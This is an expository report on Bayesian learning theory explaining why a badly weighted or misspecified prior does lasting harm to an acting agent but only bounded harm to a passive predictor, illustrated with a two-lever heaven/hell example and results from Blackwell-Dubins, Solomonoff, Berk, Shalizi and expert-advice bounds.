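# Why a wrong prior harms a Bayesian agent more than a Bayesian predictor

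## Predicting, acting, and two ways for a prior to be wrong

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about how the world works, gives each one a weight, and revises the weights by the rules of probability as observations come in. The starting weights are its prior. Whoever chooses a prior does so before seeing the evidence, so some error in it is more or less unavoidable, and much of the theory of Bayesian learning concerns the harm such an error does.

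How much a wrong prior harms a learner depends on what the learner does with its beliefs. A learner that only forecasts receives the same data whatever it forecasts, and if its prior gave the truth any weight, those data will in time correct the forecasts. When a learner acts, its actions determine which data it receives. A wrong prior can then lead it to avoid the observations that would have corrected it, or to take an action it cannot undo. Statisticians studied the forecasting case in the 1960s, and economists turned to learners that act in the 1970s. Since about 2000, much of the work has come from reinforcement learning theory, which studies programs that learn to act from rewards.

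### The predictor and the agent

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that collects many of the relevant theorems, describes learning as a passive process that observes data without affecting how they arise. A predictor is a learner that only watches a sequence of symbols and, before each one, states a probability for every symbol that could come next. An unknown source μ generates the sequence, and the predictor's statements do not affect μ.

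At each time step, an agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward, which here is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the step went. The history is the list of everything the agent has done and received so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action, and μ again stands for the true environment. A weather service is close to a pure predictor. A doctor who chooses treatments is an agent, because she sees how a patient fares only on the drug she prescribed.

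Both learners start from a list of hypotheses, each written ν, with weights w(ν) that add up to 1. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, reads w(ν) as the prior degree of belief that ν is the true environment. The weighted average of the hypotheses is the Bayesian mixture:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x),

where ν(x) is the probability of the data x under hypothesis ν. Once x has arrived, Bayes' rule replaces the prior weight w(ν) with the posterior weight w(ν) ν(x) / ξ(x). A hypothesis under which the data were twice as probable as under the mixture thus doubles its weight. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, since the rule only ever multiplies.

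The predictor forecasts with ξ, but the agent must also choose actions. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), a paper on bringing an idealised Bayesian agent nearer to practice, shows that a mixture of environments is itself an environment. The agent can therefore plan in ξ as though ξ were the real world. The policy with the highest expected reward in ξ is the Bayes-optimal policy. It contains no separate instruction to explore. The agent runs an experiment that sacrifices reward only when the later gains, averaged with the prior's weights, exceed the reward sacrificed.

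This report uses two measures of failure, log loss and regret. The log loss of a forecast is log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability the predictor gave to what happened. The loss is 0 bits if the predictor was certain and right, 1 bit if it gave the outcome a probability of 1/2, and infinite if it had ruled the outcome out. The predictor's regret is its log loss minus that of a forecaster who knew μ, and the agent's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best policy for μ.

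### Badly weighted and misspecified priors

A prior can be wrong in two ways. A badly weighted prior gives the truth a positive but small weight. A misspecified prior contains no true hypothesis. When the truth is among the hypotheses, the learning problem is realizable and the prior has a "grain of truth". More evidence can correct a badly weighted prior, but with a misspecified prior the learner can at best find a false hypothesis that is close to the truth.

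Writers on the subject often call both kinds "misspecified", which makes their results easy to misread. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to work by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, uses the word only for priors that give the true environment zero probability. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, use it for any prior that differs from the correct one. They remark that over a very long horizon it is enough for a misspecified prior to put a vanishingly small probability on the truth, which would be a contradiction under the first definition.

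Their main theorem concerns Thompson sampling, a rule by which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as though it were true. Suppose the environment is drawn from one prior but the agent uses another. If average rewards are between 0 and 1, the agent's expected total reward over H steps falls short of what it would have earned with the correct prior by at most 2H² times the total variation distance between the priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. This limit on the harm grows in proportion to the distance. But no agent can lose more than H over H steps, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below 1/(2H). It therefore covers only small errors over short runs, and a prior that gives the truth a weight of 0.4 has a large error.

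### Two levers

An example with two levers shows the effect of a large error. The safe lever gives a reward of 0.5 each time the agent pulls it. Once the agent pulls the risky lever, the reward is fixed at either 1 (heaven) or 0 (hell) for that step and every later one, whatever the agent does afterwards. The agent has two hypotheses, heaven with weight p and hell with weight 1 − p, which differ only in what the risky lever does.

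The risky lever has an expected reward of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p per step, and the safe lever pays 0.5. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore pulls the risky lever only if p exceeds 0.5. Waiting does not help it decide, because the safe lever pays 0.5 under both hypotheses and so the posterior never changes. Giving more weight to the distant future does not change the agent's choice either, because each lever's expected reward is the same at every step.

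If the prior gives the truth a weight of 0.4, the agent's regret is 0.5 a step forever in both worlds. If heaven is true, then p = 0.4, so the agent stays with the safe lever and earns 0.5 a step instead of 1. If hell is true, then p = 0.6, so the agent pulls the risky lever at once and earns 0 a step instead of 0.5.

A predictor with the same prior watches somebody else pull the risky lever. It had given probability 0.4 to what it now sees, so it loses log₂(1/0.4) = 1.32 bits. The posterior weight of the truth then goes to 1, and the predictor loses nothing more. In general, its total regret cannot exceed log₂(1/w(μ)) bits, and here it equals that limit. The predictor would lose about 10 bits in total if the truth had a prior weight of 0.001, and 1.03 bits if it had a weight of 0.49. The agent loses 0.5 per step at any of these weights, because its choice depends only on whether p is above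 or below 0.5.

The agent fails differently in the two worlds. In heaven, it fails because it never gathers the evidence it needs. One pull would settle the question, but the prior makes that pull look like a bad bet. The agent's forecasts are still correct, since it expects 0.5 at every step and receives 0.5. It has learned everything it can on-policy, that is, about the histories its own choices produce. Leike proves that a Bayesian agent with a grain of truth generally comes to estimate the value of its own policy correctly, but notes that the theorem does not cover actions the agent never takes. His dogmatic prior, devised with Hutter, uses this gap to keep an agent following almost any policy by making it believe that any departure would probably lead to hell.

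In hell, the risky lever is a trap, an action that causes a large and irreversible loss of future reward. The agent does gather the evidence, and its posterior is exactly right after the first pull, but by then no action can use that knowledge.

No policy does well in both worlds, so it may seem unfair to blame the prior for this. Suppose an agent pulls the risky lever at the start with probability q and otherwise never pulls it. Its expected regret per step is 0.5(1 − q) in heaven and 0.5q in hell. These add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* makes the same point with two environments in which the first move, left or right, leads permanently to heaven or hell, with the directions swapped between the two. Hutter likewise notes that some classes of environments admit no policy that becomes optimal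 in all of them. The objection has merit, since an agent whose weights matched real frequencies could do no better on average. But it also shows how acting differs from predicting, because a single predictor can do well in both heaven and hell while losing only one or two bits.

### When the lever lets go

To see how much of this is due to the trap, suppose that the agent can return to the safe lever after a bad pull, and that it values a reward one step later at γ times the same reward now. Trying the risky lever once is then worthwhile if p + (1 − p)γ/2 > 1/2, which simplifies to p > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). For γ = 0.99 this threshold is about 0.01, whereas with the trap it was 0.5 for every γ. An agent with weight 0.4 on heaven would now pull the risky lever, find out which world it is in, and lose at most a single reward of 0.5.

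Even when actions are reversible, an agent may never try a good one if its prior gives too little weight to that action being good. In an example from *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), safe arms succeed with probability 1/2, and risky arms succeed with probability 3/4 or 1/4. A Thompson sampler that will play for T rounds starts with a weight of only 1/T² on the better value for each risky arm. It plays a risky arm only if it draws that value, and with a fixed number of arms the chance that this ever happens in T rounds is of order 1/T. It therefore earns about 1/2 per round when a good risky arm would have earned it 3/4. The paper calls this prior misspecified, although the truth always has positive weight.

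The result is compatible with the remark by Simchowitz and colleagues that a vanishing weight suffices over a long horizon, because the weight in the 2024 example shrinks as the run gets longer, fast enough that the extra rounds never make up for it. With a fixed weight, however small, a Thompson sampler would eventually draw the good value and try the arm. This holds in bandit problems, where every arm remains available after every pull, but it doesn't help an agent that has already pulled the risky lever in hell.

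### Four cases

Two kinds of learner and two kinds of wrong prior make four cases.

| | Badly weighted prior | Misspecified prior |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor** | Bounded total loss: 1.32 bits with the levers | Loss may go on for ever |
| **Agent** | Loss may go on for ever: 0.5 a step with the levers | Loss may go on for ever, even if every action is reversible |

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives two examples of a misspecified predictor, both using a coin. The predictor assumes that the flips are independent with some fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely, so after h heads in n flips it gives heads the probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin in fact alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles at 1/2, which is the best hypothesis available to the predictor. It still loses about 1 bit per flip indefinitely, while a forecaster who knew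 the pattern would lose nothing. If the coin instead gives 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, the forecast never settles. At the end of each long run, the predictor gives a probability near 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but the next run is twice as long and consists entirely of the other side.

The lever example understates how badly a misspecified agent can do. If the prior puts all its weight on hell when heaven is true, the agent stays with the safe lever, just as it did at 0.4, and suffers the same loss. A predictor shown the pull would suffer an infinite loss, and Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* notes that an environment with no weight has no effect on the average that the agent maximises, so a policy can do arbitrarily badly there and still be Bayes-optimal.

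A false model can cause an agent lasting harm even without a trap. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) reports simulations of Thompson sampling with a false model, in which the posterior moved towards wrong parameter values and stayed there. Average regret levelled off at a constant, so total regret kept growing in proportion to time. This case has the least settled theory of the four. In February 2026, *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026), a separate paper with a similar title, still called the behaviour of Thompson sampling under misspecification "poorly understood" and began its analysis with a bandit that has only two arms.

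## 1962 to 1994: why a predictor recovers from a badly weighted prior

In the lever example a single observation settles the question, so the predictor takes its whole loss of 1.32 bits at once. Most data are less decisive. It takes many flips to tell a coin that lands heads six times in ten from a fair one, so a predictor that gave the true bias little weight corrects itself gradually. Two results cover this general case, and both hold for any positive weight on the truth, however small. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the predictor's forecasts of the whole future converge to the true probabilities. In 1978 Ray Solomonoff published a bound on the predictor's total error along the way.

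### Merging of opinions

The true source μ and the predictor's mixture ξ each assign a probability to every event about the infinite sequence of observations, such as "the third symbol is a 1" or "the symbol 0 never occurs". Blackwell and Dubins assumed that μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, which means that every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ξ.

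They measured disagreement by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical, and 1 if one gives probability 1 to an event that has probability 0 under the other. After n observations, μ and ξ each give a probability distribution over all future observations. Under absolute continuity, the distance between these two distributions tends to 0 as n grows, with probability 1 under the true source μ.

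The conclusion is strong because it covers events that no finite amount of data can settle. Leike's example is the claim that all ravens are black, which no number of sightings can prove. If the true source never produces a raven of another colour, a predictor with a grain of truth still assigns this claim a probability that tends to 1.

A badly weighted prior always meets the absolute continuity condition. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w(μ)μ(A), so ξ(A) ≥ w(μ)μ(A) for every event A. Since w(μ) > 0, μ(A) must be 0 whenever ξ(A) = 0. Absolute continuity is a slightly weaker requirement than positive weight. Leike describes a source that produces a 1 with probability 2/3 until the first 0 appears, and behaves like a fair coin from then on. A predictor that puts all its weight on a fair coin gives no weight to this source, but the first 0 arrives with probability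 1, and every later forecast is exactly right. On average, three forecasts are wrong, and they add a total of about 0.25 bits of log loss.

*The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) uses betting to prove the convergence. Suppose one forecaster is sure that a coin is fair, and another is sure that it lands heads with probability 0.6. On every flip, the first pays the second 9 dollars for heads and receives 11 dollars for tails. The first expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = 1 dollar per flip, and the second expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = 1 dollar per flip. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of winning an average of a dollar per flip in the long run, which the other considers impossible. Miller and Sanchirico show how to build such a series of bets whenever two forecasters keep disagreeing by some fixed amount.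 Forecasters who keep disagreeing about probabilities therefore also disagree about what is possible, which absolute continuity rules out.

The fair-coin forecaster also shows how strict the condition is. The forecaster gives a positive probability to every finite sequence of heads and tails, but it is certain that the long-run share of heads is 1/2, and no data will change that.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives a more usual proof, which follows the ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) as the data x accumulate. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is the truth's current weight divided by its initial weight. Under absolute continuity it converges, and its limit is positive with probability 1 under μ. Once further data can barely change the ratio, μ and ξ must give those data nearly the same probabilities. After n observations, the distance between their predictions, averaged over μ, is exactly half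 the absolute difference between the ratio and its limit, averaged over ξ.

How long the ratio takes to settle depends on the sources. For example, a predictor might give weight 1/2 to each of two sources that behave like fair coins except at the millionth flip, which is certain to be heads under one and tails under the other. Its distance from the truth stays at 0.5 for 999,999 flips and then drops to 0. Any number could replace the million, so no single rate of convergence holds for all cases. In *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, Vovk (2023) calls the theorem and his own extension of it "merely asymptotic", and contrasts them with results about the next observation alone, which come with explicit numbers.

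### The price in bits

Solomonoff's bound is a result about the next observation, and its derivation takes only a few lines. It starts from dominance, the inequality ξ(x) ≥ w(μ)μ(x) for every data sequence x. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

log₂ [μ(x)/ξ(x)] ≤ log₂ [1/w(μ)].

The left side is the predictor's regret on x, and the limit applies to every sequence, of any length, including very unlucky ones.

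The next step is to average the left side over the sequences of length n that μ produces. The average is the KL divergence between μ and ξ, the expected extra log loss from forecasting with ξ when μ is true:

KLₙ(μ, ξ) = Σ μ(x) log₂ [μ(x)/ξ(x)] ≤ log₂ [1/w(μ)].

The probability of a whole sequence is the probability of its first symbol, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Write eₜ for the KL divergence between the forecasts that μ and ξ make for symbol t, given the symbols before it. The chain rule for KL divergence then gives

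KLₙ(μ, ξ) = E[e₁] + E[e₂] + … + E[eₙ] ≤ log₂ [1/w(μ)],

where E is the expectation under μ. None of the one-step errors eₜ can be negative, and the limit on the right does not depend on n. The sum therefore stays below the same limit even over an infinite run, and the expected errors must tend to 0.

Suppose the truth has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The total expected error is then at most 20 bits. At most 200 steps can have an expected error above 0.1 bit, since 200 × 0.1 = 20, and at most 2,000 steps can have one above 0.01 bit. These steps need not come first. The predictor that waits for the millionth flip has its one bit of error at that flip and none before it, so the bound limits the total error but not how late it can occur.

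Solomonoff stated his result in terms of squared differences between probabilities. Pinsker's inequality, given in Leike's thesis, converts a bound in bits to that form. It says that the square of the total variation distance is at most half the KL divergence in natural units (one bit is 0.693 of these). With 20 bits, the expected squared distances add up to at most 0.5 × 0.693 × 20 = 6.93. If the data are zeros and ones, the distance at each step is the gap between the two probabilities of a 1, so the root-mean-square gap can be 0.1 or more at no more than 693 steps.

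If the source is deterministic, a predictor that only has to name the next symbol, and always names the one with the highest probability under ξ, makes at most 20 mistakes in this example. At each mistake, the symbol that occurred had probability 1/2 or less, so ξ(x) falls by at least half. By dominance, ξ(x) never falls below 2⁻²⁰, so this can happen at most 20 times.

When the source is random, even a forecaster who knows μ makes mistakes, so the fair measure of a predictor is how many extra mistakes it makes compared with that forecaster. Leike proves that if the more likely of two symbols always has a probability of at least 1/2 + ε, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most the KL divergence, in nats, divided by ε. For a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ and ε = 0.2, the bound is 69, however long the run. When the source is close to a fair coin, the number of extra mistakes may keep growing,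 but only roughly as the square root of the number the informed forecaster makes, so their share of the total approaches zero.

### A worse prior, or a different computer

The same argument limits how much more a predictor can lose when a bad prior is made worse. Suppose we divide the truth's weight by 2ᶜ and spread the freed weight over the other hypotheses. Every hypothesis still has at least 2⁻ᶜ times its old weight, so the new mixture gives every sequence at least 2⁻ᶜ times its old probability. The log loss on any sequence therefore rises by at most c bits. Making the truth about a thousand times less likely at the start adds no more than 10 bits to the predictor's total loss, whereas a far smaller change could cause the agent with the two levers unlimited loss.

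Solomonoff wanted a prior that covers every source whose probabilities a program can compute. He built it from a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The prior probability of a string is the chance that the machine's output begins with that string when its program is chosen by coin flips. A program of ℓ bits contributes 2⁻ˡ, so patterns with short programs receive most of the weight. If a 1,000-bit program generates an infinite sequence, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses about it. Leike applies Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to this prior and concludes that the predictor's forecasts of the whole future converge to the truth for every computable source.

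The construction leaves open which universal machine to use, and the choice affects the forecasts. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a string that starts with ten zeros. On a natural machine, a program that prints only zeros is shorter than one that switches to ones after ten zeros. On an artificial machine, the switching program can be shorter, and the predictor may then expect a one next.

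The invariance theorem limits the effect of this choice. A universal machine U can simulate any other universal machine U′ with a translator program of a fixed length of c bits. Every program for U′ therefore becomes a program for U that is c bits longer, and the shortest programs for any string differ in length by no more than a constant. The two priors therefore satisfy ξ_U(x) ≥ 2⁻ᶜ ξ_U′(x), the same inequality that results from cutting every weight by a factor of 2ᶜ. Using U instead of U′ adds at most c bits to the predictor's cumulative log loss on any data. Neth combines this inequality with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to show that all Solomonoff priors eventually agree.

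But c can be very large. A translator of a million bits, about 125 kilobytes, would allow ten million steps, each with an expected error of 0.1 bit. Leike accepts that c can rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds for all machines. He also notes that on a computable sequence, the probability the predictor gives to the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function, even though the number of wrong guesses is small.

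Neth's own objection is that any real predictor has to approximate Solomonoff's prior, because no program can compute it, and computable approximations based on different machines do not always converge to each other. The theorems guarantee recovery only for the ideal predictor, so an approximation may not recover from a badly weighted prior.

### Players who predict each other

Economists took up merging because players in a game have to predict one another. In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists had long used this idea to describe rational play, but it was less clear how players who start with different beliefs would reach an equilibrium.

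In Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), each player knows their own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the other players' strategies, and chooses the best strategy given those beliefs. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually used, players who update by Bayes' rule learn in the long run to predict future play accurately, and so reach a Nash equilibrium. In a working-paper version for two players, Kalai and Lehrer required each player's beliefs to contain a grain of truth, meaning they had to give positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy. These players act as well as predict, but the theorem covers only what happens on-policy, under the strategies they actually follow.

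A grain of truth is harder to guarantee in a game than with a coin. A coin does not respond to beliefs about it, but each player chooses a best response to beliefs about the other player, who is reasoning in the same way. Miller and Sanchirico cite John Nachbar's result that if both players consider only a countable list of strategies, the best responses to those strategies need not be on the list. They add that if all players somehow agreed on one suitable list beforehand, most of the learning would already be done.

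*Impossibility of predicting* builds on the work of Kalai and Lehrer and of Nachbar. It describes very simple games of incomplete information, in which players do not know everything about each other's payoffs. The players almost never learn to predict their opponents even approximately, and they almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium. This result weakens the claim that rational players will normally satisfy the condition of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but it does not contradict the theorem itself.

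### Continuous classes, where no single hypothesis has weight

*Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* (Kalai and Lehrer, working paper 1992, journal version 1994) distinguishes two kinds of convergence. Strong merging, the kind Blackwell and Dubins proved, covers every event in the infinite future. Weak merging only requires the forecasts to become accurate for any fixed number of upcoming observations, which is enough for many purposes.

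The difference matters when the hypotheses form a continuum. A predictor with a uniform prior over a coin's possible biases gives each exact bias, such as 0.65, zero weight. This prior falls between the two kinds of wrong prior, because the true bias is among the hypotheses and every interval around it has positive weight, but the true bias itself has none. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not apply. If the bias is 0.65, the long-run share of heads is certain to be 0.65, but the predictor gives that event zero probability after any number of flips, so its distance from the truth over the infinite future is always 1. Its forecast of the next flip still tends to 0.65, so it merges weakly with the truth.

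QuantEcon simulated a coin with this bias and two predictors with continuous priors, one initially giving heads a probability of 1/9 and the other 8/9. After 600 flips, their probabilities for the next flip differed by only 0.011, but the distance between their forecasts of the whole future was still 0.23, down from 0.99. QuantEcon approximates this distance as 5.85/√n after n flips at this bias, so it would take about 340,000 flips to reach 0.01. The two forecasts of the infinite future slowly converge to each other, but neither converges to the true distribution.

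With a continuous class, the total regret no longer has a fixed limit. Before any flips, a predictor that considers all biases equally likely gives each possible number of heads, from 0 to n, the same probability, 1/(n + 1), and divides it equally among the orders in which those heads can fall. A forecaster that knows the coin's bias also gives each of these orders the same probability, and those probabilities sum to at most 1. It can therefore give the observed sequence at most n + 1 times the probability that the predictor gave it, so the predictor's regret is at most log₂(n + 1) bits. This limit is about 10 bits after a thousand flips and 20 after a million. It keeps rising, but the average regret per flip tends to 0, which did not happen for the predictor faced with an alternating coin.

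The limit is higher when more probabilities are unknown. For a die with six unknown probabilities, the same counting argument gives a limit of about 93 bits after a million rolls. In general, the limit for m symbols grows like (m − 1) log n.

Some predictors do well most of the time without ever achieving even weak merging. Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, introduced almost weak merging, which requires forecasts of the near future to become accurate except on a vanishing share of steps. Leike applies their results to a coin whose bias no program can compute. Solomonoff's mixture gives this coin no weight, but it includes coins whose biases are fractions as close to the true bias as one likes, so its forecasts merge almost weakly with the truth.

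A prior that gives weight to hypotheses close to the truth does not always lead a predictor to the truth. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed this in 1986 for estimating a fixed quantity from measurements with random errors. The distribution of the errors is unknown, except that it is symmetric, so the predictor needs a prior over infinitely many unknown quantities. Diaconis and Freedman constructed priors that look reasonable and give positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth, in a standard sense of closeness. For some true error distributions, the posterior still concentrates around wrong values of the quantity, however many measurements arrive. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not apply here, because the true distribution is not absolutely continuous with respect to the predictor's mixture.

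## From 1966: what a predictor keeps when all its hypotheses are false

Solomonoff's bound and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem both require a prior that covers the truth, and such priors are rare in practice. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, remarks that one seldom knows that any hypothesis in a statistical model describes the source exactly. If none does, the posterior cannot settle on a true hypothesis, but statisticians can still work out where it concentrates and how much worse the resulting forecasts are.

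### The nearest false hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied independent observations from one fixed distribution. He proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier. Of the hypotheses the prior allows, this set contains those closest to the truth in KL divergence.

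Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and the predictor considers only the biases 0.6 and 0.5. The KL divergence from the truth is 0.031 bits per flip for the first and 0.119 for the second, so each flip adds an average of 0.088 bits of evidence for 0.6 over 0.5. After 100 flips, a predictor that began with even odds will typically hold odds of about 430 to 1 in favor of 0.6. It is nearly certain of a false hypothesis because a posterior weight only compares a hypothesis with the others in the prior.

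The carrier can contain several hypotheses, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles among them. This can happen even with a fair coin, if the predictor considers only the biases 0.4 and 0.6. Both are equally far from the truth, and starting from even odds, the odds on 0.6 are 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. Over time that difference reaches arbitrarily large positive and negative values, so the predictor keeps alternating between near-certainty of 0.6 and near-certainty of 0.4. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a modern form of Berk's result for much larger classes of hypotheses and gave conditions that determine how fast the posterior concentrates.

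Shalizi dropped the assumption that observations are independent. He assumed instead that, for each hypothesis, the log of the ratio of the data's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis, divided by the number of observations, converges to a constant. This constant, called the hypothesis's divergence rate, is its KL divergence from the truth per observation. The assumption is a form of ergodicity, which roughly means that one long stretch of data is representative of the whole process. Shalizi also required that the prior not give too much weight to hypotheses for which this convergence is slow. Under these conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest divergence rates. Inspecting the prior is not enough to check all the conditions, because they also depend on the true source.

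His main example is a source of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. Under each of the predictor's hypotheses, the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols, for some finite k, and no symbol ever has probability zero. All of these hypotheses are false, because another 1 must follow whenever the current run of 1s has odd length, and the run can be longer than any fixed k. Hypotheses with longer memories come closer to the truth, so the posterior keeps drifting towards them and no single hypothesis keeps its weight. The forecasts still approach the true probabilities on average, even though the predictor always gives a positive probability to the string 010, which this source can never produce.

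In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy call Shalizi's theorem the best result they found for Bayesian prediction when no hypothesis is true, but object that it assumes ergodicity. Shalizi thinks the assumption could perhaps be weakened, but he finds it hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed if a hypothesis's past performance were no guide to its future performance.

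### A coin with doubling blocks

Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a doubling coin, which gives 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. The coin's past performance is a poor guide to its future flips. The predictor again uses Laplace's rule of succession, forecasting heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips.

After the third block, the coin has given 5 heads in 7 flips, and the rule gives heads a probability of 6/9 = 2/3. The next 8 flips are all tails, which makes 10 tails in 15 flips, so the rule gives tails a probability of 11/17 = 0.647. The next 16 flips are all heads. In general, after blocks of lengths 1, 2, 4, …, 2ᵏ, there have been n = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 flips. If the last block was heads, the number of heads so far is 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 2ᵏ = (2ᵏ⁺² − 1)/3. Adding 1 and dividing by n + 2 = 2ᵏ⁺¹ + 1 gives exactly 2/3.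 After a block of tails, the probability of tails is slightly below 2/3 and approaches it as the blocks grow. The forecast returns to 1/2 about a third of the way through each new block and is near 2/3 for the other side by the end, so it never converges.

Berk's theorem does not apply here because the flips are not independent draws from one distribution, and Shalizi's assumption fails too. For example, the hypothesis that heads has probability 0.6 has an average loss of about 0.93 bits per flip after each long block of heads and 1.13 after each long block of tails, so the average never settles. The alternating coin is easier for the predictor because the share of heads converges to 1/2, and the posterior can converge with it.

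### A bound for every sequence

The posterior's behaviour thus depends on the source, but one guarantee about the predictor's loss does not. Dominance, ξ(x) ≥ w(ν)ν(x), holds for every hypothesis ν in the prior and every data sequence x. Taking logarithms gives

log₂ [1/ξ(x)] ≤ log₂ [1/ν(x)] + log₂ [1/w(ν)].

The left side is the predictor's log loss on x. The right side is the loss from using ν alone, plus a constant. Solomonoff's bound is the case in which ν is the true source, but the inequality also holds when ν is false, and even when the data do not come from a random source. The regret against each hypothesis on any countable list therefore does not grow with the number of observations, whatever generates them, as *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) states. If the k-th hypothesis has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the predictor's loss never exceeds that of the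 thousandth hypothesis by more than 20 bits.

If a random source μ does generate the data, subtracting the loss of a forecaster who knows μ from both sides and averaging gives

KLₙ(μ, ξ) ≤ KLₙ(μ, ν) + log₂ [1/w(ν)].

Over 1,000 flips of the coin with bias 0.7, the hypothesis 0.6 has an expected error of about 31.2 bits. A predictor that starts with equal weights on 0.6 and 0.5 has an expected error of at most 32.2 bits. In the long run, the predictor's average error per step is no higher than that of its best hypothesis.

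Laplace's rule gives no single bias positive weight, so a logarithmic term replaces the constant. The counting argument that limited the rule's regret to log₂(n + 1) bits does not depend on the coin having a fixed bias, so it holds for any sequence of n flips and for whichever bias fits that sequence best in hindsight.

The first ten blocks of the doubling coin contain 341 heads and 682 tails. The best fixed bias for these 1,023 flips is 1/3, which loses about 939 bits. Laplace's rule loses about 944 bits, 5 more than the best bias and within the limit of 10. The predictor has done almost as well as the best of its hypotheses, but even that hypothesis predicts these flips poorly. A forecaster who gave heads 1/2 every time would lose 1,023 bits, and one who knew the pattern would lose none.

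Once somebody has thought of a better hypothesis, the predictor can add it to the list with little risk. If the predictor moves a weight of 0.001 to the doubling pattern, its total loss on this coin can never exceed 10 bits. If the coin turns out to have a fixed bias after all, the change adds at most 0.0015 bits to the loss.

### Advice from experts

Log loss suits this argument because it turns products of probabilities into sums, but a similar guarantee holds for any loss that lies between 0 and 1 in each round. In prediction with expert advice, a learner receives recommendations from several experts in each round and chooses one to follow. The experts can be people, programs or hypotheses, and none of them has to be right. *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction Problem* (Ryabko, 2011) describes this setting as one in which the data can be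 any sequence and the learner sees every expert's loss after each round.

The learner gives each expert i a starting weight w(i) and after each round multiplies it by e^(−η × loss), where loss is the expert's loss in that round and η is a positive number that sets how strongly losses change the weights. In each round it follows one expert, chosen with probability proportional to its current weight. When η = 1 and the loss is log loss with natural logarithms, this update is Bayes' rule.

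After T rounds, the sum of all the weights is at least w(i)e^(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is the total loss of expert i. This is dominance again. The sum also cannot be too large. If the learner's expected loss in a round is ℓ, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) shows that the sum shrinks in that round by a factor of at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). Multiplying these factors over all rounds, comparing the result with the lower limit and taking logarithms gives

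L ≤ Lᵢ + ln [1/w(i)]/η + ηT/8,

where L is the learner's expected total loss. With N equally weighted experts, the best choice of η makes the learner's regret against every expert at most √(T ln N / 2). For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds this is 186, or less than 0.02 per round. After a million rounds the limit per round is below 0.002. Total regret can now grow, which it could not do with log loss and a countable list, but the average still tends to 0.

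This guarantee depends on two facts about prediction. First, the learner can see every expert's loss, even for experts it ignored, because tomorrow's weather shows how good each of today's forecasts was. Second, the forecasts do not change the data, so an expert's record shows what the learner would have lost by following that expert all along. An agent generally has neither advantage, as the two-lever example showed.

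### Classes too large to average

Even for prediction, the bound of log₂[1/w(ν)] bits applies only if ν has positive weight, and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many hypotheses. Laplace's rule works for a continuum of biases because similar biases give similar probabilities, but other uncountable classes are harder to handle.

Ryabko compared two prediction tasks. In the first, the realizable case, a member of a given class generates the data. In the second, the data can be anything, and the predictor must do as well as the best member of the class. If error means total variation distance over the whole future, as it did for Blackwell and Dubins, any predictor that succeeds at the first task also succeeds at the second. If error means average KL divergence per step, the second task is strictly harder.

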